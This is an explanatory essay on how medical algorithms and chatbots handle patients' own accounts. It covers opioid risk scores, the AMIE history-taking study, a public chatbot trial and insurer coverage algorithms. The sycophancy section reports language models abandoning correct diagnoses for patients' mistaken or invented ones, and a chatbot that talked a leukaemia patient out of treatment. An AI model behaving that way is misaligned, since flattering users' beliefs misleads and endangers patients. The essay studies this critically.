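Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that patients in this position suffer testimonial injustice: others give their word less credibility than it deserves, for reasons unrelated to its reliability. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) builds the argument around a woman called Kathryn. In July 2020, a hospital told her how high some of her risk scores were and discharged her while she was still unwell. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

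The argument is that clinicians treat the score as more credible than the patient without adequate justification, and that this wrongs the patient as a source of knowledge, on top of any pain that goes untreated.

For the first step, Pozzi relies partly on interviews in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records, except for acute conditions they could verify. Patients with chronic pain would rarely qualify for that exception, because they usually have nothing a doctor can verify. But the interviews concerned prescription records in general, so they can't show what a score adds. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* reports that nobody is sure how much clinicians rely on the scores. Cases like Amirault's and Kathryn's make it likely that some clinicians do what Pozzi describes, but not that most do.

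### Whether the scores earn their credibility

Pozzi gives several reasons for the second step. In a shorter piece, *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, she mentions automation bias, misleading correlations that misclassify patients, and the difficulty of spotting a mistake that software repeats everywhere. In the longer paper she adds that a pattern across a population may not hold for an individual patient. These are reasons for caution, but almost any medical prediction applies population patterns to individuals. Whether the score should outweigh the patient's word depends on how often the score is right.

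Bamboo Health reports that its original overdose model had a precision of 75% in the training data, meaning that 75 of every 100 people it flagged had died of an overdose. Its sensitivity was 57%, meaning that it flagged 57% of those who had died, and it left 81% of the other people unflagged. These figures are consistent only if about half of the people in the calculation had died, but in the full training data about 1 in 100 had. Among 10,000 people with 100 deaths, a model with the same rates would flag 57 of those who died and 1,881 of the 9,900 who did not, so its precision would be about 3%. Overdose deaths are probably even rarer among ordinary patients, because the company chose how many survivors to include.

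The model did worse in a second state, on data from 2017 to 2023. It flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not, which is little better than chance. The highest scores were more informative. The odds of dying were about 4.4 times as high for people who scored 600 or more as for those who scored below 200. Bamboo Health points out that illicit opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, had become a much larger cause of death by then.

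*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the model from the company's 2023 specifications. The team used two large datasets, California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. They tried several statistical methods and added details such as patients' age and neighbourhood income. The precision of their models ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against the company's 0.75.

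Wang and colleagues did not test NarxCare itself, and their models predicted different outcomes from the company's. In the California data, the outcome was starting medication for opioid addiction, and in the claims data it was a diagnosis of opioid-related harm. Because the claims data did not identify pharmacies, that version lacked one of NarxCare's most important inputs. The team suggests that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

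A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that most patients didn't have the outcome. About 1% of the California patients and 11% of people in the claims data had it. At those rates, the sensitivity and specificity Bamboo Health reports would give a precision of about 3% and 27%, respectively, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found. The low figures therefore don't show that the company hid something, but they do suggest that 75% is a poor guide to what a high score means in a clinic.

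If a pharmacist refuses opioids to 100 people flagged by a model with a precision of 0.32, the best in the study, about 32 of them will have the outcome and 68 will not. With a precision of 0.01, about 99 will not. Even the 32 may be telling the truth about their pain, since someone can be in severe pain and also be at risk from the drug that relieves it.

*External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) tested a different score, which the medical records company Epic builds into its software. The team followed 704,764 primary care patients seen at three health systems between April 2021 and December 2022. None had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. The team counted how many received that diagnosis or had an opioid overdose in the next 12 months.

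| Epic's label | Diagnosis or overdose within a year | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 185 | 2,480 |
| Low risk | 2,177 | 699,926 |

Epic's score gave a high-risk label to 185 of the 2,362 patients who had the outcome, a sensitivity of about 8%. It labelled the rest low-risk. About 7% of all patients with a high-risk label had the outcome.

The low-risk label was still right for almost everyone who had it, because only about 3 in 1,000 of those patients had the outcome. The score also ranked patients fairly well. When one patient had the outcome and another did not, it rated the first as riskier about 82% of the time. The danger is that doctors will use the label as a reason to stop listening. If a woman with a low score says she has begun taking more tablets than her doctor prescribed, her statement matters much more than the score. A doctor who reassures her because her score is low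 has disbelieved her too, though she was reporting a problem and not asking for a drug.

None of these studies compares a score with the patient's own account to see which is right more often. The closest evidence is a study of 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, which Bamboo Health cites in *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022). The researchers checked Narx Scores against a World Health Organization questionnaire on which people report their own drug use. Buonora and colleagues note that the score had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. Its agreement with the questionnaire was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

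The study used self-report as the standard for judging the score, so it is awkward evidence for trusting the score over the patient. Supporters of the score could reply that people answer a research questionnaire more honestly than they answer a pharmacist who might refuse them a drug. They may well be right, but the study did not test this.

### Injustice without a prejudiced person

Pozzi's third step faces an objection from the theory it draws on. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who developed the concept of testimonial injustice, had in mind a listener who believes someone less because of a prejudice about their social identity, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. A pharmacist who refuses a customer because of a score may have no such prejudice, and the logistic regression used to calculate the score can't hold one.

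Pozzi replies that the injustice is structural. When an institution routinely uses a score, it can exclude what patients say without any one person deciding to do so. A second doctor might correct the first one's prejudice, but both will see the same score, and the patient has few ways to contest it.

This reply is stronger if certain groups get undeservedly high scores, because then social identity matters even though nobody is thinking about it. Some evidence suggests they do. In the pharmacy study, people who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work, and people with worse pain, were the most likely to have a high score that the questionnaire did not support. Buonora and colleagues also cite research in which 20% of patients who met a common definition of "doctor shopping" had cancer, which can require visits to several specialists.

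Part of the case against the scores is weaker. Pozzi and Oliva say that the scores draw on criminal history, which would put Black patients at a disadvantage because police arrest them more often. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) said that the predictive scores might include criminal justice data, but Bamboo Health says that NarxCare has never contained such data, and Axios corrected its article to reflect this. Pozzi wrote before the company published the scores' inputs and their approximate weights in September 2023, so her complaint about secrecy is now less accurate.

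The wider definition of testimonial injustice does not require prejudice, only that the reason for doubting someone is unrelated to how reliable they are. On that definition Pozzi has a stronger argument than the one about social groups, because the Overdose Risk Score estimates a risk of death, not a tendency to lie. A patient on a high dose for severe pain may have a high score because the pain is real. A doctor can reasonably cite the score when discussing the danger of another prescription, but citing it as a reason to doubt the pain uses it for something it does not measure.

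Laboratory tests are a useful comparison because doctors rightly believe some of them over their patients. If a man says he has taken no opioids this week and a urine test finds one, his statement and the result conflict on the same fact. The result can be wrong, but a laboratory can check it with a more precise method. An entry in the prescription database can similarly contradict a patient. If a woman says that no other doctor prescribes opioids for her and the database shows that one did last Tuesday, she and her doctor have something specific to discuss. She may have forgotten or lied, or the entry may belong to another patient.

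A score of 632 does not contradict anything a patient has said. Bamboo Health says its reports show which medicines pharmacies dispense, not how the patient uses them. A doctor cannot check the score with a second test, as a laboratory can, because repeating the calculation would give the same number. The doctor would have to go back to the individual prescriptions and ask the patient about them, as the company recommends.

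### The company's defence and the FDA

Bamboo Health's main defence is that NarxCare informs a decision that belongs to the clinician. Its documents repeatedly warn against using the scores as the sole justification for giving or refusing medication. *About NarxCare*, an earlier information sheet from when the company was called Appriss Health, told providers always to discuss concerns with the patient before changing a treatment. The company also says that race, ethnicity, insurance status and method of payment play no part in the scores. Patients who believe that a clinician wrongly refused them a drug can complain to the state's database administrator or medical board.

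If clinicians followed this advice, the scores would displace very little, but a warning in a manual is poor evidence that they follow it. The company has also described its product inconsistently. Its current FAQ says the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, while the 2023 overview described the score as an indicator of the likelihood of such a death. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar conflict. Marketing materials said that the score was only for raising awareness, but user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of scores. If the FAQ is right, clinicians have even less reason to let the score outweigh what a patient says.

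Supporters can fairly say that NarxCare scores carry some information. Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, studied 5,424 people who had hip replacements at a US health system between 2016 and 2022. Those with overdose scores above 100 before surgery reported smaller improvements a year later and were less satisfied. A surgeon could use such a score to plan extra help with pain. The researchers measured improvement by asking the patients, so their results give no reason to doubt what high-scoring patients say.

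The Veterans Health Administration uses risk scores differently. Its software, STORM, estimates the risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event, and a high score prompts staff to review the patient's case and consider ways to make treatment safer, so the patient's account can still matter. McElfresh and colleagues report that researchers used randomised designs to study STORM's effect on patients, whereas nobody had clinically evaluated NarxCare's overdose score by 2023. STORM is less accurate, however, for veterans who are older, female or not white.

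In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit research group, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. Bamboo Health told Axios that the product was "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the FDA rejected the petition on 21 July because it was "not within the scope" of the agency's petition process. The FDA also rejected a petition about children's painkillers, saying that its procedure does not cover requests for enforcement, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Petition Procedures No Place For OTC Acetaminophen Pediatric Dosing Enforcement*.

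The rejection therefore did not settle whether NarxCare is a medical device or whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues say that FDA guidance treats software giving a risk score for a disease or condition as a device function that needs oversight, which seems to cover NarxCare. But they add that the company has not had to provide the kind of evidence the agency asks of device makers.

### What the model learns to predict

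Developers of a risk score choose a training target, the outcome that the model learns to predict, and that choice determines what counts as a mistake. NarxCare's target was death from an overdose, so refusing treatment to a patient who then spends a month in severe pain does not count as an error if she survives.

An algorithm's prediction target can also disadvantage patients whom nobody suspects of anything. *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) discusses a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict costs. US healthcare spends less on Black patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from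 17.7% to 46.5%. Hardalupas calls such cases contributory injustice, which means shutting people out of deciding how others understand their experience. The patients had no chance to describe their needs, so the problem was not that anyone disbelieved them.

In a 2021 study of knee X-rays, an AI model instead supported patients' reports of pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict from the X-ray how much pain each patient had reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seemed to come from physical problems in the knee that the standard grades had missed, and not from something outside the knee,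 such as stress.

The model could find this damage only because its developers treated the patients' reports as the correct answers. If they had trained it on radiologists' grades, it would have learned to overlook the damage as the radiologists did. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, though the remaining pain is just as real. This was a research model, and the study did not test whether using it improved treatment.

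Even a model trained on self-report can displace an individual's word if a surgeon believes its prediction of mild pain over a man who says his knee keeps him awake. But his report is at least evidence that the prediction is wrong, whereas nothing Amirault could say about her pain would have been evidence that her score was wrong.

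## Chatbots that take the medical history

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot that takes a medical history depends on what the patient tells it, and it may collect more than a doctor has time to hear. But patients mostly answer the questions they are asked, so whoever chooses the questions also influences what patients say.

### How the interview works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that interviews patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that patients at a Boston clinic used in 2025. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, with detailed instructions for the task but no extra medical training.

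AMIE begins by asking the patient what is wrong. As the patient answers, it updates hidden notes that contain a summary of the case, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the facts still missing and a draft treatment plan. It chooses each question to fill a gap or to help decide between diagnoses. If a man reports chest pain and the list includes both angina and a strained muscle, AMIE might ask whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs or when he twists.

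Before giving an assessment, AMIE repeats its understanding to the patient and invites corrections. It then suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor and answers any questions. The doctor receives a summary and the full transcript.

### How questions widen or narrow an account

Patients often leave a consultation without mentioning something that worries them. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, cite interviews in which patients and doctors blamed this on short visits and embarrassment, among other things. They also cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients, in which patients reported a median of two symptoms and their doctors one. A chatbot doesn't keep other patients waiting, so it can ask what else is wrong and give the patient time to find their medication box.

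A chatbot can also word its questions well every time. In a study of 20 family doctors and 224 patients, doctors who asked whether there was "something else" to discuss left fewer concerns unaddressed than they had before, and their visits did not take longer.

Yet an interview built around a list of diagnoses can narrow what the patient says. In 302 recorded consultations, patients gave longer descriptions and mentioned more symptoms when the doctor opened with a general question than when the doctor asked them to confirm a problem already named. A chatbot working through its list may ask many confirming questions. If the right diagnosis isn't on the list, a patient can answer every question truthfully and never mention the symptom that would have revealed it. AMIE's certainty would not indicate the problem, because Brodeur and colleagues found that it grew by a similar amount during the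 conversation whether the final list was right or wrong.

The chatbot's summary can narrow the patient's account again, as an ambient scribe's can. Sorin and Klang warn that "I think this is anxiety" could become "Symptoms caused by anxiety", which would turn the patient's guess into a finding. They want summaries to keep the patient's words where a medical term would change the meaning, and to record that a patient denied a symptom only if the patient did.

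The largest trial reviewed tested a chatbot called PreA before specialist visits at two centres in China, with 2,069 patients in the analysis. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used it found communication with the specialist easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44. They spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so they had more total time to describe their problem but less time with a doctor. In the comparison group, specialists received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so the trial can't show whether PreA works better than a short paper form.

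### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The Boston study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched each conversation live on a shared screen, with orders to stop it if the patient asked, became very distressed by the chat or seemed at risk of harm. Halfway through, the team switched AMIE to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because replies had become slow. The *Lancet* published the study on 8 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*.

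Of the 114 patients who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. An earlier version of the paper reported only three such remarks. In one, the supervisor corrected AMIE for treating a patient's past operation as upcoming. These results therefore show how safe AMIE was with a doctor watching, and the patients knew that the doctor was there.

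The study also left out many of the patients for whom a missed detail would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the team excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants had to have a single complaint, speak English as their main language and use a computer, since the set-up didn't work on phones. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

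Two people had to leave the study during the chat because one wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health. Neither concern matched the reason for the visit in the clinic's records. This is weak evidence that such an interview can bring out concerns that a booking form misses, though the study had no way to follow them up.

Doctors completed a survey after 60 of the 98 visits, and they had read AMIE's transcript or summary before 44 of them. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that they found it helpful in preparing for 33 of those visits and said it could have changed their approach in 25. One doctor rated it somewhat harmful, because a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

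These are the opinions of the doctors who replied. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved the visits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the research.

To check AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the top three in 73 (75%) and in first place in 55 (56%). In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment rather than a confirming test. Some of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced them, AMIE got credit for matching its own suggestion. But this can't explain most of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test.

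AMIE also drafted a treatment plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Specialists in internal medicine compared these plans with the doctors' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. In an earlier simulation study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, doctors had not outperformed AMIE in any area.

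In the Boston comparison, the doctors could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. This extra information may partly explain the doctors' advantage on practicality and cost. Because they could read the transcript, the study can't show how good their plans would have been without AMIE. With only 98 patients, finding no significant difference in safety is weak evidence that the plans were equally safe.

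### When the user decides what to say

AMIE leads its interviews, but people using an ordinary chatbot at home have to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

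When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

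In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Users had to pick it out from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct.

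The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, which limits what the trial can show about self-report. People reading about a terrible headache are more likely to leave out how bad it is than people who have one, but real patients may be frightened or in too much pain to type. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. AMIE's questions are meant to draw out those symptoms too, so its better results in Boston don't contradict the trial. The two studies differed in their models, users and who led the conversation.

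All three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones working alone would probably do better on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether people using newer models would also do better. The Boston study used newer models, but its patients described their own illnesses and AMIE asked the questions, so it isn't a replication of the trial.

The trial gives a reason to doubt that a replication could use LLMs in place of human participants. When the team had LLMs play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Their scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard.

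### Models that give way to a mistaken belief

A chatbot can also fail by giving too much weight to what a patient believes. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited. Both disagreed with the chatbot, but Riley still refused treatment. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

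Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree too readily with users. To measure it, Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases as patients' own accounts of their symptoms. Nine LLMs each read the cases and ranked five possible diagnoses. Another LLM, playing the patient, then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms, so any move towards that diagnosis was a response to pressure rather than evidence.

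The team varied how wrong the patient's belief was. It could be a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". The team also varied the patient's manner. For instance, one type of patient had read something worrying online, and another had asked a different AI.

On average, the models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those in which it was a plausible alternative. They did so most often, 43.0% of the time, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. The current free models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted patients' mistaken diagnoses least often.

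| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a plausible but wrong one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B (Gemma with medical training) | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The middle column includes changes to a third diagnosis that the patient had not proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's own suggestion in 10.7% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time on average. These changes did harm overall, although reconsidering can be sensible when the first answer was wrong. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, accuracy on exam-style cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

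Bean and colleagues' experiment suggests that these rates, which came from simulated patients, may not carry over to real conversations. The cases also contained more medical language than most patients would use, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. The comparisons between models are probably more informative than the exact percentages.

A model that gives way like this neglects the patient's self-report, even though it may appear to take the patient seriously. In the benchmark, the symptoms the patient described pointed to one diagnosis, but the model dropped it because the patient preferred another. Patients know best how tired they are and when the tiredness began, but a blood test can help to settle whether an underactive thyroid is the cause. Sorin and Klang's approach separates symptoms from a suspected cause by recording the suspected cause as the patient's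 concern.

Resisting every objection would be no better. People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, and a model that never changed its diagnosis would repeat the dismissals they complain of. The model should reconsider when an objection contains new information, such as that the pain started before the fall and not after it. If the patient says only that she doesn't believe the diagnosis, the model should ask her why.

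### What the doctor still hears

In the Boston clinic, AMIE generally added to the patient's account without displacing it. AMIE collected the patient's report, but the doctor could also hear it directly at the appointment, and the patient could still change the outcome by mentioning something new. The transcript also let the doctor see the patient's own words and what AMIE had failed to ask.

How much the appointment protects the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. In interviews with Brodeur and colleagues, the ten doctors who saw the most study patients said that visits had shifted from gathering information to checking it, which left more time for advice and shared decisions. But checking can easily turn into the kind of confirming question that drew fewer symptoms from patients in the 302 consultations. If AMIE never asked a woman with a cough whether she had brought up any blood,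 a doctor who begins, "You've had this cough for two weeks, is that right?" may get a yes and move on without asking about blood either. Some of the supervising doctors also worried that clinicians would fix on the diagnoses AMIE had suggested.

The risk is greater where the chatbot acts as a filter because someone acts on its summary before meeting the patient, as a nurse might when deciding who needs to be seen first. Sorin and Klang want urgent symptoms to go to staff as soon as the patient mentions them.

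Doctors also do not always read the patient's answers. In 16 of the 60 visits with a completed survey, the doctor had not had a chance to look at AMIE's output beforehand, so what the patient had typed could affect the visit only if it came up again in conversation.

Sorin and Klang conclude that existing studies do not show whether AI interviews help clinicians identify a patient's main concern more accurately. They propose asking patients before the interview what they want to discuss, then checking whether those concerns appear in the conversation, the summary and the doctor's assessment. The chatbot must not see the patient's list, because it could then copy the concerns instead of eliciting them through its questions.

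## Algorithms that decide how much care is covered

A doctor and a patient can agree on a care plan and then find that the insurer won't pay for it. Few people can afford weeks of nursing care themselves, so the insurer's decision often determines whether a patient gets treatment.

Insurers use utilisation review to decide how much care to cover. They may do this before treatment starts (prior authorisation) or during treatment, when they decide whether to keep paying (concurrent review). Both are common in post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that people need after a hospital stay, often provided in a skilled nursing facility.

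Most disputes over algorithms concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise have traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more when they spend less on care. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. A facility that earns more when patients stay longer also has a financial interest in recommending longer stays. Insurers argue that these facilities vary too much in cost and quality for them to pay without checking.

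### From a forecast to an end date

The best-known algorithm in these disputes is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. It estimates how many days of care the patient will need and gives a target discharge date.

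A forecast like this can be useful without displacing anyone's judgment. A nursing facility that expects a woman to go home in about 17 days can have grab rails fitted in her bathroom by then. The forecast becomes a decision if the insurer stops paying on day 17 because of it.

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired those who departed from the projections. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the 1% target, set for 2023, to naviHealth's internal documents. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee could allow one patient five extra days, but would have to offset them by sending other patients home sooner than projected.

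Even an excellent forecast of recovery time would make a poor date for ending coverage. Suppose a man has a broken hip, and half of patients like him are ready to go home within 17 days. A forecast of 17 days is then as good as a single number can be, but an insurer that stops paying on day 17 will stop too early for the other half. Whether this man is in the slower half depends on things his therapist can see, such as whether he can get from his bed to the toilet.

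The records show how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. If an insurer cut some of those stays short, the software could underestimate how much care later patients need, unless naviHealth corrects for this.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He spent weeks in a nursing facility without exercise while the bones healed, before his doctor allowed him to start physical therapy. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His therapist noted weakness and reduced movement. Lokken's family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility a year later.

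A patient can win an appeal and still lose coverage soon afterwards, as Glennette Kell did. Surgeons had immobilised her leg with a metal frame in August 2023, and her doctor referred her for about three months of post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage after about two weeks. An independent reviewer reversed that decision on 27 September, but the insurer had sent her another denial the day before. In October the same reviewer agreed with the insurer that she no longer needed skilled nursing. She says she could not yet walk, and she paid about $10,000 to stay.

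Families of two patients who had died filed the suit in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients joined later. They want to represent everyone UnitedHealth treated the same way. They mainly allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide coverage, whatever the treating doctor advised. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyer Simeon Morbey points out that most of the named patients lost coverage about 8 to 19 days into a stay. Either an algorithm or human reviewers who look at every case after a week or two could produce that pattern. A better test would be to compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the date nH Predict had projected.

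UnitedHealth denies the allegation, saying in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that physician medical directors made the decisions and AI did not. It calls the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that includes naviHealth, describes nH Predict as a tool for supporting care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. One detail in the complaint gives the defence some support. The letter rejecting Lokken's appeal mentioned that he could feed himself and needed little help with grooming, so somebody had looked at information about him. But that was after coverage had ended, and the letter doesn't show how anyone chose 20 July.

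In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which claims could go ahead. A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling makes no findings about what nH Predict did.

UnitedHealth had first argued that the patients sued too early because none of them had finished the four-level appeals process that Medicare law requires. Tunheim waived the requirement. If the allegations were true, the company sent a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that got close to the end, so almost nobody could finish the process.

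The company's other argument, preemption, is the rule that federal law overrides state law in certain areas, and it defeated five of the seven claims. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted reasonably or in bad faith under state law, the court would have had to judge how the company made coverage decisions, which Medicare's rules already govern. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because they rest on documents in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. A court can compare the company's conduct with that promise without applying Medicare's rules.

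The case therefore now depends much more on who made the decisions than on whether they were right. UnitedHealth kept its promise if medical directors read each file and reached their own view, even if many of the denials were mistaken. But if they signed whatever nH Predict projected, the plaintiffs can argue that no physician made the decisions. Tunheim did not say how much thought a physician must give a patient's case to count as having decided it.

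UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence it had to produce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce the savings on post-acute care that it projected from buying naviHealth, records from its AI Review Board, and pay, performance and disciplinary records for the staff who made recommendations about post-acute care. It does not have to produce the software's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether employees could depart from the projections, but will find it harder to show how accurate the projections were. The magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth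 used nH Predict to decide coverage.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class on behalf of all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable. The court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the company wanted to add a filed-rate defence, which is generally the argument that customers can't recover part of a price that a regulator has approved. This matters here because the patients say they would have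 paid less, or not joined, had they known how UnitedHealth reviewed claims.

### The suits against Humana and Cigna

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth's software and faces a proposed class action with nearly identical allegations, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

The case against Cigna concerns PxDx, a tool that checks whether Cigna covers the claimed procedure for the diagnosis given. It does not forecast anything. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors can't have opened the patients' files, and their signatures added nothing to the software's result. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it reviews claims for inexpensive tests and procedures after patients have had them. In that case, a denial would leave a patient with a bill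 but would not stop the treatment. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million members.

### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The Lokken complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on patients winning about 90% of appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With so few appeals, the 90% figure shows very little about how many denials are wrong.

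Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. At those rates patients appeal 20 of them and win 18, and nobody reviews the other 9,980. If all of those were correct, 18 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, or 0.18%. If all of them were mistaken, 9,998 were wrong, or 99.98%. More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then:

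*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

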